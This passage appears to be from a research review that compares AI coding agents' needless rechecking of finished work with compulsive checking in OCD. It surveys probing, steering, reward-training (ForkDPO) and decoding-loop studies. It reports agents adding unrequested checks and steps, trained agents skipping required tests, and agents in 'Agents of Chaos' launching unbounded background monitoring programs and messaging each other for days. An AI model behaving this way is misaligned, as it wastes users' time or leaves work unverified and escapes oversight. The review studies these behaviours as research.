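Woody, Lewis and colleagues (2005), in *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing*, tried to remove the feeling with hypnosis. They recruited 91 people who respond strongly to hypnosis and 58 who hardly respond. Some participants imagined touching something disgusting, and some were told that washing would bring little or no satisfaction. Blocking satisfaction significantly prolonged washing in the people who respond strongly to hypnosis, but not in the others. This difference makes it less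 likely that participants simply did what the experimenter seemed to want, although people who respond strongly to hypnosis may also be more willing to act on a hint.

A study of patients gives stronger support. In *When Too Much Is Not Enough*, Hinds, Woody and colleagues (2012) asked 57 patients with washing compulsions and 57 healthy people to put a hand into a bin of wet nappies, dry nappies or clean plastic-foam beads. The researchers measured each person's sense of threat from small changes in heart rhythm. The nappies alarmed both groups about equally, but after 30 seconds of washing, the patients' alarm had fallen much less. When allowed to continue, the patients washed for longer than the healthy people and still felt less satisfied.

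Another 13 patients, who had checking compulsions, calmed down normally after washing. The fault may therefore affect only the kind of danger a patient worries about, but the sample was small and the experiment didn't test whether checking calmed them.

These findings suggest that the problem is stopping rather than an exaggerated first reaction. But they also fit Rigoux and colleagues' simulation of cooks. Someone who believes that washing often fails would still be worried after 30 seconds, even if their sense of completion works perfectly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask patients after the short wash how likely their hands are to be clean. If patients said their hands were almost certainly clean but kept washing, that would support the theory that the sense of completion is missing. The difference in heart rhythm was no longer significant once people had washed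 for as long as they liked, so the completion signal may be weak rather than absent.

In *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005) object that some of the theory's predictions are too vague to test and that earlier research contradicts others. They also doubt that a single faulty mechanism can explain such a varied disorder. The finding that washing calmed the checkers in the normal way helps answer the last objection, but only if a patient can lose the stopping signal for one kind of danger and keep it for others.

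*The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD* also describes a missing feeling, but it explains rituals as a way to compensate for it. In this later theory, patients have trouble sensing when they have done enough, so they rely on substitutes such as fixed rules. For example, a rule of washing exactly ten times gives them a definite point to stop.

An agent could have a counterpart to the feeling of completion without feeling anything. Researchers can measure how likely an agent is to submit its work at any point in a run, but a low probability after a passing test would only describe the problem. To explain it, they would have to find an internal state that represents the task as complete and normally makes submission more likely, but fails to do so when the agent rechecks.

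### Reading confidence from a model's internal activity

A model computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text it processes. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer the model has just reached is correct. They can then compare the probe's score with what the model does next.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with six models that reason at length before answering. The researchers split the models' reasoning at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and had another model mark whether the answer reached in each part was correct. They trained probes to predict this from the internal activity at the end of each part. For most combinations of model and task, the probe scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one more than 70% of the time (guessing would achieve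 50%). The best result, on hard competition mathematics, was over 90%.

In one model, the probes could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it. Their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning, and 79% at best.

The researchers then stopped the reasoning once the probe's score was high enough, which shortened it by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models hold information about correctness but don't use it efficiently to decide when to stop.

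Other work suggests that models could cut much of their reasoning. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for trial answers at each step and found that 41 to 52% of their reasoning came after they first reached their final answer. Some of those later steps may have been reasonable checks, so that share is an upper limit on the waste.

At first sight, these models resemble the patients in the bucket task. There are several reasons to be cautious about the comparison:

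- The probe may be detecting something other than confidence. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that long answers and answers to hard questions go wrong more often. Once the paper allowed for difficulty, internal activity early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions. It still helped to separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation.
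- The signal may not carry over to other kinds of work. For one model, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 82% on similar problems but only 56% on logic puzzles. All of these tasks were single questions, not runs in which an agent uses tools.
- The scores may be too rough to say when to stop. In three of the 24 combinations of model and task, the probe's estimates were off by 13 or 14 percentage points on average. In the worked example, the choice between testing and stopping depends on smaller differences than that.

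Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Similarly, someone's handwriting may show that they are tired, but they don't use it to decide when to go to bed. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explicitly distinguishes between information a probe can read and information the model uses.

The patients' reported confidence did not match what they did. In models, the mismatch can instead be between internal information and stated confidence. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect when a calculation used corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether the final answer looked plausible.

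The 24% saving also doesn't show that the models ignored the information completely, since they might have reasoned for much longer if they had. A more direct test would use the method of the bucket task to measure how much the chance of continuing falls as the probe's score rises. If it hardly falls, the comparison with patients becomes stronger.

The same measurement would help with models that reach an answer and keep reversing it. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), overthinking often begins when a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning, so the model may have good reason to be unsure. If the probe's score falls before each reversal, the model's behaviour follows its internal estimate. For reversals to fit the pattern of confidence not governing action, the score for one answer would have to stay high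 while the model kept abandoning it.

### What would settle the matter

To find out whether confidence governs a model's checking, researchers have to change the internal confidence signal and see whether the checking changes. Two experiments show that such interventions can work.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model on an arithmetic puzzle until it verified its answers in a very regular way. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, could stop it from verifying. This shows that the model needs these heads to verify its answers, but not that low confidence activates them.

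*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a confidence-related signal in Gemma 3 27B by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The model could answer a question or abstain. It abstained 66.5% of the time when the researchers lowered the signal as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it. This is good evidence that confidence sometimes governs what models do. However, the researchers derived the pattern from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. Adding the pattern could therefore have directly made the model less likely to abstain, without making it more confident in its answer.

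In the equivalent experiment for checking, researchers would pause an agent just after a test passed. They would need an internal signal that separates sound results from unsound ones within the same task, so that the signal doesn't merely reflect the task's difficulty. They would record the signal's level, raise it in some copies of the run, and count how many copies reran the test.

| Signal before the rerun | Effect of raising it | Likely explanation |
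|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer reruns | The agent doubts the result |
| High | Fewer reruns | Confidence governs checking, but the agent requires too much of it |
| High | No change in reruns | Confidence does not govern checking |

The last result would need a further test, because the researchers might have changed the wrong signal. They would have to show that the same change affects something else that should depend on confidence, such as the agent's stated confidence or whether it abstains. Even then, they would not know what was causing the reruns. For example, a standing instruction to test could override confidence without any fault in the agent.

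Researchers should also raise the signal after a test has failed or its output has been lost. The survey reports that excessive deliberation can be suppressed by pushing a model's activity away from its pattern during reflection and towards its pattern when carrying out steps. Such an intervention might stop useful checks along with useless ones. If raising the signal made agents submit work that had just failed its test, it would have weakened their checking in general, and the drop in reruns would be weak evidence about how confidence affects checking.

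## Explanations from training, decoding and software

An agent may check its work again because its training never discouraged the second check, because the method that picks each word made it repeat itself, or because a programmer forgot to limit how often the harness calls the model. These explanations don't involve memory, doubt, habit or confidence.

### Why an outcome reward leaves extra checks alone

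*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* examines "silent forks", which are turns where the agent's choice of action doesn't affect the score. All the possible actions have the same chance of success, but only some are proportionate.

Suppose a test has just passed, and the agent now submits with probability 0.6 or reruns the test with probability 0.4. Either way, the scoring program accepts the final code 98% of the time. The expected reward is

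0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.98.

If training raised the chance of submitting to 0.9, the expected reward would still be 0.98. In general, if every action a has probability π(a) and the same chance c of success, then

expected reward = Σ π(a) × c = c,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Training changes a model's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward, called the policy gradient. Since no change in the probabilities at this turn raises it, the turn contributes nothing to the gradient. Methods that credit each step with how much it improves the chance of success have the same problem, because no step here improves it.

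The researchers made 368 small tasks from 34 open-source projects to see whether real excess starts at such turns. They collected successful runs by an agent built on Qwen3.5-4B and found 317 points where a run first became excessive. At 316 of them, neither the excessive action nor the proportionate alternative changed the project's files, so both led to the same score. The remaining case involved editing a test file before rerunning the test.

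This is strong evidence for these tasks, but they were very easy. In most of them, the agent had to run a test, or add one entry to a list and then run a test. On a harder task, an extra test could find a bug, and an outcome reward would then favour running it.

### How much of the excess is real

The researchers also ran four larger models on 48 tasks from projects that the small model had not seen in training, each with and without a stated amount of checking. The table shows the share of runs with excess:

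| Model | Amount stated | Amount not stated | Not stated: ran all the tests | Not stated: other excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.6% | 64.0% | 49.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.7% | 78.5% | 52.9% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 51.1% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 54.7% | 43.2% |

Much of the behaviour behind the high figures in the third column may have been reasonable. In 26 of the 48 tasks, the version without a stated amount told the agent only to "See whether the tests pass now and tell me the result." This named no test, so running all of them was a natural way to follow it. Those tasks make up 54% of the total, and each model ran all the tests in 50 to 55% of its runs, which suggests that the agents ran everything mainly when the instruction didn't say which test to run.

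It is also debatable whether some of the other checks were excessive. Nine tasks asked the agent to run a test "a few times" and report whether it was stable. In a similar training task, after three passes, Opus 5.5 usually ran the test ten more times, noting that the test was fast. These extra runs count as excessive under the study's rules, but they could have changed the answer, because a test that fails one time in ten would pass three runs in a row 73% of the time and thirteen in a row only 25% of the time.

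The clearest evidence of excess therefore comes from the runs with a stated amount, where the rates were 2.6 to 21.4%. The small model's rate was 6.8%, and about half of those runs repeated the named test. The rules also covered unrequested files and edits, so not all of this excess was checking.

### Training at the fork

If rewarding success can't discourage needless checks, developers could reward only runs that succeed without them. The researchers tried this on the small model with GRPO, a training method in which a model attempts each task several times and learns from the differences between its scores. After 12 rounds, the rate of excess checking without a stated amount rose from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

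The reward was too rare to learn from. In 71% of the groups of attempts where no amount was stated, every attempt got the same score, usually because none was free of excess. Suppose a run has five silent forks and the model has a 50% chance of acting proportionately at each. Only one run in 32 would be free of excess, and about 17% of groups of six attempts would contain such a run. At any single fork, however, half of the model's actions would be proportionate.

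The researchers therefore developed ForkDPO, which trains the model at the fork. A program replays a successful run and marks the first excessive action. The model then writes up to twelve new actions from the same history, and the program keeps the first that does only what the task still requires, such as submitting when the required test has already passed. If none qualifies, the researchers use a submission from another run. Training then makes the proportionate action more likely relative to the excessive one.

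As a comparison, they gave another copy of the model the same kind of training but moved the pairs against excess to random turns. All figures below are for tasks with no stated amount:

| | Before training | Pairs at silent forks | Pairs at random turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with excess | 70.3% | 58.9% | 67.7% |
| Ran all the tests | 53.6% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Other excess | 16.7% | 6.3% | 14.6% |
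| Median time per run | 143 seconds | 90 seconds | 128 seconds |

The method clearly reduced repeated runs and small extra checks. When the instruction stated the amount, the number of runs that repeated the named test fell from 14 to 1. The comparison with random turns is weaker evidence, because only about 21% of the moved pairs rejected an excessive action. It mainly shows that a model won't learn to avoid an action that its training examples rarely contain.

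The model ran all the tests almost as often as before, even though this was the rejected behavior in 136 of the 317 pairs meant to discourage excessive checking. It may have learned poorly from those pairs, or it may have kept following the plain meaning of "see whether the tests pass".

In an earlier round, the researchers trained only against excessive checking, using 55 pairs of preferred and rejected actions. Afterward, agents submitted without running the required test in up to 11.9% of runs on new tasks. On the tasks that had supplied the pairs, the share of runs in which agents completed the work fell from 99% to 70%. The rejected actions were mostly test runs, and the preferred actions were often submissions. A model can fit such pairs by learning to submit instead of testing, without learning to look for an earlier result.

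The researchers then added pairs from just before the first required test, where the preferred action was to run the test and the rejected one was to submit. This eliminated the early submissions and restored completion, but much of the reduction in excess disappeared. On the tasks that had supplied the pairs, excess was 29.2% before training, 6.2% after the one-sided training and 21.9% after training on both kinds of pair. The second training run also made smaller changes to the model and went through the data fewer times, so the added pairs may not be the only reason for the smaller reduction.

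One-sided training seems to have made the small model less willing to test in general, as we would expect if needless and necessary checks shared a threshold. But the final version of ForkDPO, which used many more pairs of both kinds, nearly eliminated repeats of the named test, while only 1.6% of runs with a stated amount skipped the test. Training can therefore largely separate the two kinds of check.

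### Where the extra checks came from

If submitting and rerunning a check earn the same reward, the reward creates no gradient for or against rerunning. This explains why excessive checking persists through training, but not how it began.

Excessive checking may come partly from imitation. Much of the text that a model learns to reproduce before reward training may show careful work, including checks that turned out to be unnecessary. A model that copied those checks at the same rate would check more than it needed to, and a later outcome reward would do little to change this. Researchers could test this explanation by counting extra checks in copies of a model saved before reward training began. The silent-forks study started with a finished model, so its results can't show whether imitation is a cause.

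The extra checks could also come from reward training on turns where checking helps. When a test can catch a real bug, running it makes success more likely, so an outcome reward strengthens testing. Because a model uses the same weights at every turn, this tendency may carry over to turns where tests don't help. The proof about silent forks doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what those turns themselves contribute to training. If so, extra checks should become more common as reward training proceeds, especially on tasks where tests often catch bugs.

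Developers may also have rewarded visible care directly. A person or program that scores reasoning could prefer an answer that includes a check, whether or not the check was useful. There is no direct evidence that this caused the reruns, and companies seldom publish enough about their training for outsiders to find out.

Instructions are easier to study. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommended telling agents that they "MUST plan extensively before each function call" and reflect extensively afterwards. With this and two other reminders, the model's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified rose by close to 20%. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* recommended having Claude reflect on and check its work, and Anthropic's *Claude 4 best practices* advised giving it verification tools for long tasks. Developers had good reason to follow this advice, since the models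 of the time often did too little.

Later advice warns instead that models may search or use tools too much. *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes GPT-5 as thorough by default and suggests telling it when to stop gathering information and not to repeat queries. A third-party summary, *OpenAI GPT-5 prompting guide*, adds that older instructions to be thorough made GPT-5 search too much. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions than earlier models did. Prompts written to make older models use a tool more often may therefore make the newer ones use it too often.

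Most of these warnings concern tools and searches, not rechecks. But according to *The Six Month Audit*, a third-party checklist, Anthropic now advises deleting instructions such as "Verify before done" because they cause needless verification without improving quality. The checklist paraphrases Anthropic's advice, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic recommends.

Current advice still includes instructions to check. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for GPT-6.2 includes a sample instruction to "check that your work fully satisfies what the user asked for" and complete any remaining verification before finishing. Another sample instruction is "Do not second guess yourself". An agent given both has to work out when a final check becomes second-guessing. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance GPT-5.6* recommends the highest reasoning-effort setting for tasks that need more exploration and verification, so a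 developer's choice of setting could also affect how much an agent checks.

Requests for thoroughness in prompts can't be the whole explanation, however. The standing instructions printed in the silent-forks study explain how to issue commands and how to submit, but contain no request for tests or verification. The agents still added checks. At most, such requests increase a tendency that the models already have.

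### Loops that come from choosing words

Decoding is the step in which software picks the next piece of text using the model's probabilities. The software usually picks at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely piece.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied repetition loops in nine reasoning models. They gave each model problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

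All nine models looped at low temperatures, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. Size made a large difference at a temperature of zero, where a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Looping was also more common on harder problems for every model except Phi-4-reasoning. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

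OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to reason by imitating a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses overall, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. If it had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping.

They give a simple proof of how such errors could produce a loop. Suppose that at some point in a problem, the teacher has probability p of repeating an easy action and probability 1 − p of taking the one step that makes progress. The easy action is the same in every problem, but the right step depends on the problem and is equally likely to be any of n possible steps.

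Now suppose the student can't tell which kind of problem it has. It must then use the same probabilities every time. The probabilities that best fit the teacher's examples are the overall frequencies of the actions. The easy action appears in a share p of all the examples. Each of the other steps is right in only one problem out of n, and the teacher takes it there with probability 1 − p, so it appears in a share (1 − p)/n. The student therefore learns

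easy action: p

each step that might make progress: (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher makes progress with probability 0.70 and repeats with probability 0.30. The student also repeats with probability 0.30, but it gives each of the five possible next steps a probability of only 0.70/5 = 0.14. At a temperature of zero, the teacher therefore always makes progress and the student always repeats. If repeating returns the student to the same point, it will repeat forever. With the same p, three possible steps are enough to cause the problem, because 0.70/3 is about 0.23, which is still below 0.30.

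To test this, the researchers trained a small model on walks through a star-shaped network. Five paths led out from the centre, and only one reached the goal. In the training walks, the walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The model easily learned to return to the start but had trouble learning which path to take. At a temperature of zero, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the centre, and it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the right one was easier to learn and the loops almost disappeared.

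A higher temperature breaks such loops without teaching the model the right step. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model reached the goal about 72% of the time at a temperature of 1, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

Loops can also start when no step is hard to learn. In another version, the training walks followed one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after reaching the wrong end. The model learned probabilities close to the correct 20% for each path, but it tended to give the same path a slightly higher probability on each return. At a temperature of zero, these small differences sent it down the same path about 12 times on average. Training on walks that took untried paths more often eliminated the repetition.

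Pipis and colleagues found that real models became more likely to continue a repetition as the text recurred. They reproduced this effect in the star network by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. These examples hardly affected the model's choices early in a walk, but after the model had returned to the start several times, the probability of returning again rose towards 1.

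A study suggests that a repetitive history is a problem for agents too. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) paused agents whose histories already contained repeated actions and asked various models for the next one. Depending on the model, 21 to 59% of the answers clearly failed to respond to the repetition, for instance by continuing it. The models are now old, and another language model judged the answers, agreeing with people only about three-quarters of the time. The study also didn't measure how often the models would have chosen the same action without the repeated history, so the figures don't show that the repetition caused these choices.

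### Whether loops explain rechecks

Repetition loops differ from most excessive checks. An agent that runs a passing test twice and then submits, for example, has repeated the test only once. Severe looping is also rare at a temperature of 1, but the small model in the silent-forks study ran at that temperature and still did more than necessary in many runs.

Loops become more common on harder problems, but rechecks don't seem to require a hard problem. Agents in the silent-forks study added checks to tasks that were almost trivial, and the models that Long and colleagues studied rechecked their reasoning even on the easiest problems.

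The proof about easy and hard actions may still explain some repeated tests, because its probabilities don't depend on a low temperature. An agent can rerun a test by copying a command already in its context, but to make progress it may have to choose the right change from many plausible ones. This explanation fits the stalled run in which an agent kept running the same tests without deciding how to fix the remaining failure. It doesn't fit the opening case, where the alternative to rerunning the test was to submit. Submitting takes one fixed command given in the standing instructions, so it shouldn't be hard to learn.

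The results on looping also indirectly support the idea that imitation is one origin of excessive checking. In the Qwen and Phi-4 families, models trained to answer directly hardly looped, while versions trained on long reasoning looped much more. Long reasoning often returns to earlier steps, and Pipis and colleagues think the amount of looping depends partly on how often the training data includes such returns. Further reward training made little difference in the one pair of models they could compare. These findings concern loops, but a model could learn to make short, needless rechecks from the same examples.

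### Faults in the harness

Sometimes the repetition comes from the harness rather than the model, because the program contains a loop with no limit and keeps calling the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such faults in an agent's code without running it. The tool traces paths that lead back to an earlier step and checks whether they repeat an expensive operation, such as a model call, or keep adding to stored text. It then checks whether a firm limit, such as a maximum number of turns, applies to the whole path.

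A limit in one part of a program may not stop an agent from running indefinitely. Suppose an agent may take at most ten turns, but another part of the program restarts it whenever its answer fails an inspection. There is then no limit on how many ten-turn attempts the agent can make.

The researchers scanned 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. The tool reported 74 possible faults, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects:

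| Kind of fault | Number confirmed |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that restart the agent without a limit | 7 |
| Other feedback between parts of an agent | 5 |

One fault was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and called the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. Another project, LiteRAG, repeatedly prompted a model for a plan until it returned one in the right format. A model that kept making the same formatting mistake would receive the same request indefinitely.

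The confirmed faults affect only 0.7% of the projects, though the tool could have missed others. More importantly, a fault in the code doesn't show that an agent ever got stuck. The scan lists ways a harness can cause endless repetition, but it doesn't explain how often agents rerun tests. The agents in the silent-forks study were limited to 50 steps, and most finished long before reaching that limit.

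A transcript that shows only the model's replies can make these faults look like a problem in the model. A reader who sees the same plan ten times may conclude that the model kept going back over its work, so the transcript needs to include the harness's requests too. In the opening case, for example, the harness's format reminder may have prompted the rerun, but it didn't force it, since three of the four larger models never reran the test.

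In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to create loops with agents that ran continuously and could send messages and execute commands. A researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes, decided the files were stable and stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to record the time of each check in a file and monitor that file. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Neither program had a stopping condition. They would keep checking without any further decision by the model, so a count of the agent's own commands would miss nearly all of the repetition.

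In a further attempt, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. The agents were following their instructions, which gave them no reason to stop.

Flux had also mistaken its own messages for those of a second copy of itself when the two agents compared notes on their projects. The messages came back to it labelled with its user name. It began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's, and resolved the confusion after about six minutes. The form in which the messages reached Flux made the mistake easy, though an observer might describe it as distrust of memory.

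### Whether a psychiatric account could also be true

Explanations from training often describe how a tendency arose or why it survived, while psychiatric explanations describe the computation that produces the behaviour now, so both can be correct. For example, reward training could have left a model with too little confidence in recorded results, and that low confidence could now lead it to rerun checks whose results it already has. Similarly, a person may fear dogs because a childhood bite left them overestimating the danger.

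The missing gradient is compatible with all of the psychiatric accounts, so it isn't evidence for any one of them. An outcome reward wouldn't discourage an extra check, whether the check came from doubt, a cue or copied text. ForkDPO's success doesn't help to choose between the accounts either. Training at the fork could have raised the model's confidence in the earlier result, or made submission more likely without changing any internal estimate.

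In the proof by Pipis and colleagues, the student gives the easy action exactly the same probability as the teacher does, but it loops because it can't identify the step that would make progress. This resembles the view that people with OCD have ordinary habits but weak goal-directed control. Pipis and colleagues also found that models sometimes do overestimate the easy action, especially early in training or when the model is small, which resembles the view that the habits themselves are too strong. The resemblance is only in form, because the proof doesn't require the model to represent the outcome of either action.

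Self-reinforcing repetition is harder to reconcile with memory distrust, because it can grow even if the model's confidence in the result does not fall. If an experiment found growing repetition without a loss of confidence, the memory distrust explanation would not apply.

Psychiatry is least relevant when a fault in the harness causes the repeated checking. If the harness calls the model again regardless of its reply, the repetition doesn't depend on anything the model computes. If the harness only prompts a recheck, as a format reminder can, the prompt doesn't explain why some models run the test again while others submit.

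## What would show that agents and patients share a process

If a reliable log of past results made an agent stop rerunning its tests, that would fit memory distrust, but it would also fit an agent that had simply lost track of the results. Schulz and Scheuber propose a standard for when an experiment on a machine is evidence about a human psychiatric process. The experiment has to show that the machine's history changed something in it, that only a process shared with people can explain the change, and that the change matches one account of that process and not its rivals.

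### Comparing a machine with its own copy

To test the first part, which Schulz and Scheuber call the cause criterion, researchers compare the machine with an identical copy that did not go through the same history. They repeat the comparison many times because identical copies can respond differently to the same text. They also have to establish whether the machine lost an ability or its disposition changed, and whether the change persists in a new conversation. Diagnostic manuals use a similar rule for people. They distinguish a psychosis caused by amphetamine from an independent one partly by whether it ends once the drug has worn off.

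Schulz and Scheuber describe their earlier experiment with 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and earned the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster.

Excessive checking is harder to study this way because nobody induced it on purpose. Researchers found it in models that companies had already trained, and the researchers usually have no copies from earlier in training. Olmo 3 is an exception because versions from several stages of its training are available to run. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) used these versions to study how a model's reasoning changes with its context, and other researchers could use them to count needless checks.

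### The problem of training text

The second part is the alternatives criterion. For language models, the main alternative explanation is that the model reproduces what its training text says about patients. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after a story about a traumatic event and fell partway back after a relaxation text. GPT-4's training text includes textbooks, questionnaires and first-person reports, so the model could produce this pattern by predicting how a person would answer.

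The stove experiments would have the same problem if they were repeated with agents. Researchers could have an agent check a simulated stove 20 times and then ask it how vivid its memory was. A lower rating would be weak evidence of a shared process, because the agent could have learned from published papers that people's ratings fall after repeated checking.

Schulz and Scheuber propose two controls. When the cause is a text the model reads, researchers ask at least two models from other developers to forecast the result, once for a person who read the text and once for a model that did. If the forecasts match the result, the experiment can't distinguish a psychiatric state from a continuation of the text. Three such models correctly forecast the direction and size of both changes in the anxiety experiment.

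When training caused the change, there may be no text to show a forecaster. Researchers then take the model from before the training and put the training examples, or a description of them, in its context. If this "told copy" changes in the same way, reading that material was enough to cause the change.

Neither control is decisive. A model that shares the process might also behave as forecast, so a rule that excludes models for doing so can reject true matches. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A copy of the model that is given the description may fail to change only because it can't use the description, so researchers first have to show that it can use one on another task.

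### Separating rival accounts

The third part, the correspondence criterion, requires an experiment for which the accounts predict different results. Schulz and Scheuber take their model from research on learned helplessness. Animals that receive shocks they can't control later fail to escape shocks they could end. For decades, researchers thought the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another possibility was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals that can control the shock learn to suppress it.

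Both accounts predicted the same behaviour until Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks. The rats still learned to end them, but in a new task the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the second account, in which control suppresses passivity through that region.

Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 studies that describe a machine in psychiatric terms or induce a comparable state in one:

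| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

No study met all three criteria, and no study of a machine trained on text included either control, a forecast or a told copy. The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study. Two language models rated the studies, and no person checked their ratings. The ratings differed most on the alternatives criterion, so its counts are less certain than the finding that the controls were missing.

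### A worked case on compulsivity

Schulz and Scheuber also design an experiment, not yet run, to separate weak goal-directed control from excess habit. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then devalue an outcome, test the agents without feedback and ask which response earned what. Finally, they would silence the pathway inside the agent that links a cue directly to a response. The two accounts predict:

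| | When the agent keeps responding for a worthless outcome | Knowledge of outcomes | Effect of silencing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | After brief and long training alike | Poor | It keeps responding |
| Excess habit | Only after long training | Good | It stops responding |

Other models may be able to forecast the habit results in the first two columns from published text about habits. Such forecasts can't explain the results in the third column, because silencing changes the agent but not its input. But researchers can use silencing only if the agent has separate pathways for habits and goals, and language models seldom have such cleanly separated parts.

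The first row also covers only one version of weak goal-directed control. In another version, control is too weak to override ordinary habits. An agent with that fault would have good knowledge of outcomes, and silencing its habit pathway should make it stop checking, just as under excess habit. The two accounts would then differ only in how much training it takes for excessive checking to appear.

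### The case that models already have such processes

Some researchers think the evidence is already fairly strong. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms keep each other going. For example, guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt.

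The researchers tested twelve models and found patterns of internal activity in each that corresponded to twelve symptoms of depression and mania. Each model then answered the same 30 questions over 50 rounds, basing each new answer on its answers to the other 29 in the previous round. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers strengthened one symptom's pattern. Other symptoms of the same disorder also became more active, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped.

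The researchers also tested telling models to respond normally. The instruction worked less well when several symptoms were active together than when only one was, and the difference was larger in bigger models.

A strength of this study is that the researchers directly changed the model's internal activity. But after they stopped doing so, the model's context still included 29 answers it had written during the intervention. If the model tends to continue text consistently, the symptoms could have persisted without any psychiatric process.

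Lee and colleagues reply that a tendency toward consistency should have made single symptoms harder to correct than several together, because text about one symptom is more coherent. This is debatable, since several matching symptoms may give the model a clearer character to continue. Researchers could apply Schulz and Scheuber's standard by telling an unaltered copy of the model to play a depressed character, then giving it the same corrections. If it resists them as much as the altered model does, the character alone could explain the result.

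In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained two models to choose depressed or paranoid responses to 1,000 everyday situations, answering only with the number of an option. Afterwards, the models gave more probability to negative or threatening completions of neutral sentences. Copies trained to choose healthy responses provide a good comparison. However, the options described the symptoms in words, so the study also needs a copy that is told about the symptoms but not trained to choose them.

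Neither study concerns checking, and Lee and colleagues deliberately left out symptoms that consist of movements or processes. But researchers could adapt Milano and Marocco's method by training one copy of a model to check again and a second copy to move on. If the first copy then assigned less confidence to accurate records than the second did, that would support the idea that checking itself causes distrust.

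Rodents can help researchers study schizophrenia even though they may not have delusions, so a language model might help them study compulsive checking even if it feels nothing. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a machine could play this role, but point out that a rodent, unlike a language model, has never read a description of schizophrenia. If a learner trained only by trial and error, with no text, developed needless checks under the same rewards as a language model, neither imitation nor a character from training text could explain those checks.

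### Predictions for checking

The same approach can help distinguish between the explanations of excessive checking. The table gives derived predictions, not results. Each cell shows how an intervention should change needless checking if that row's explanation is correct. A question mark means the explanation makes no clear prediction.

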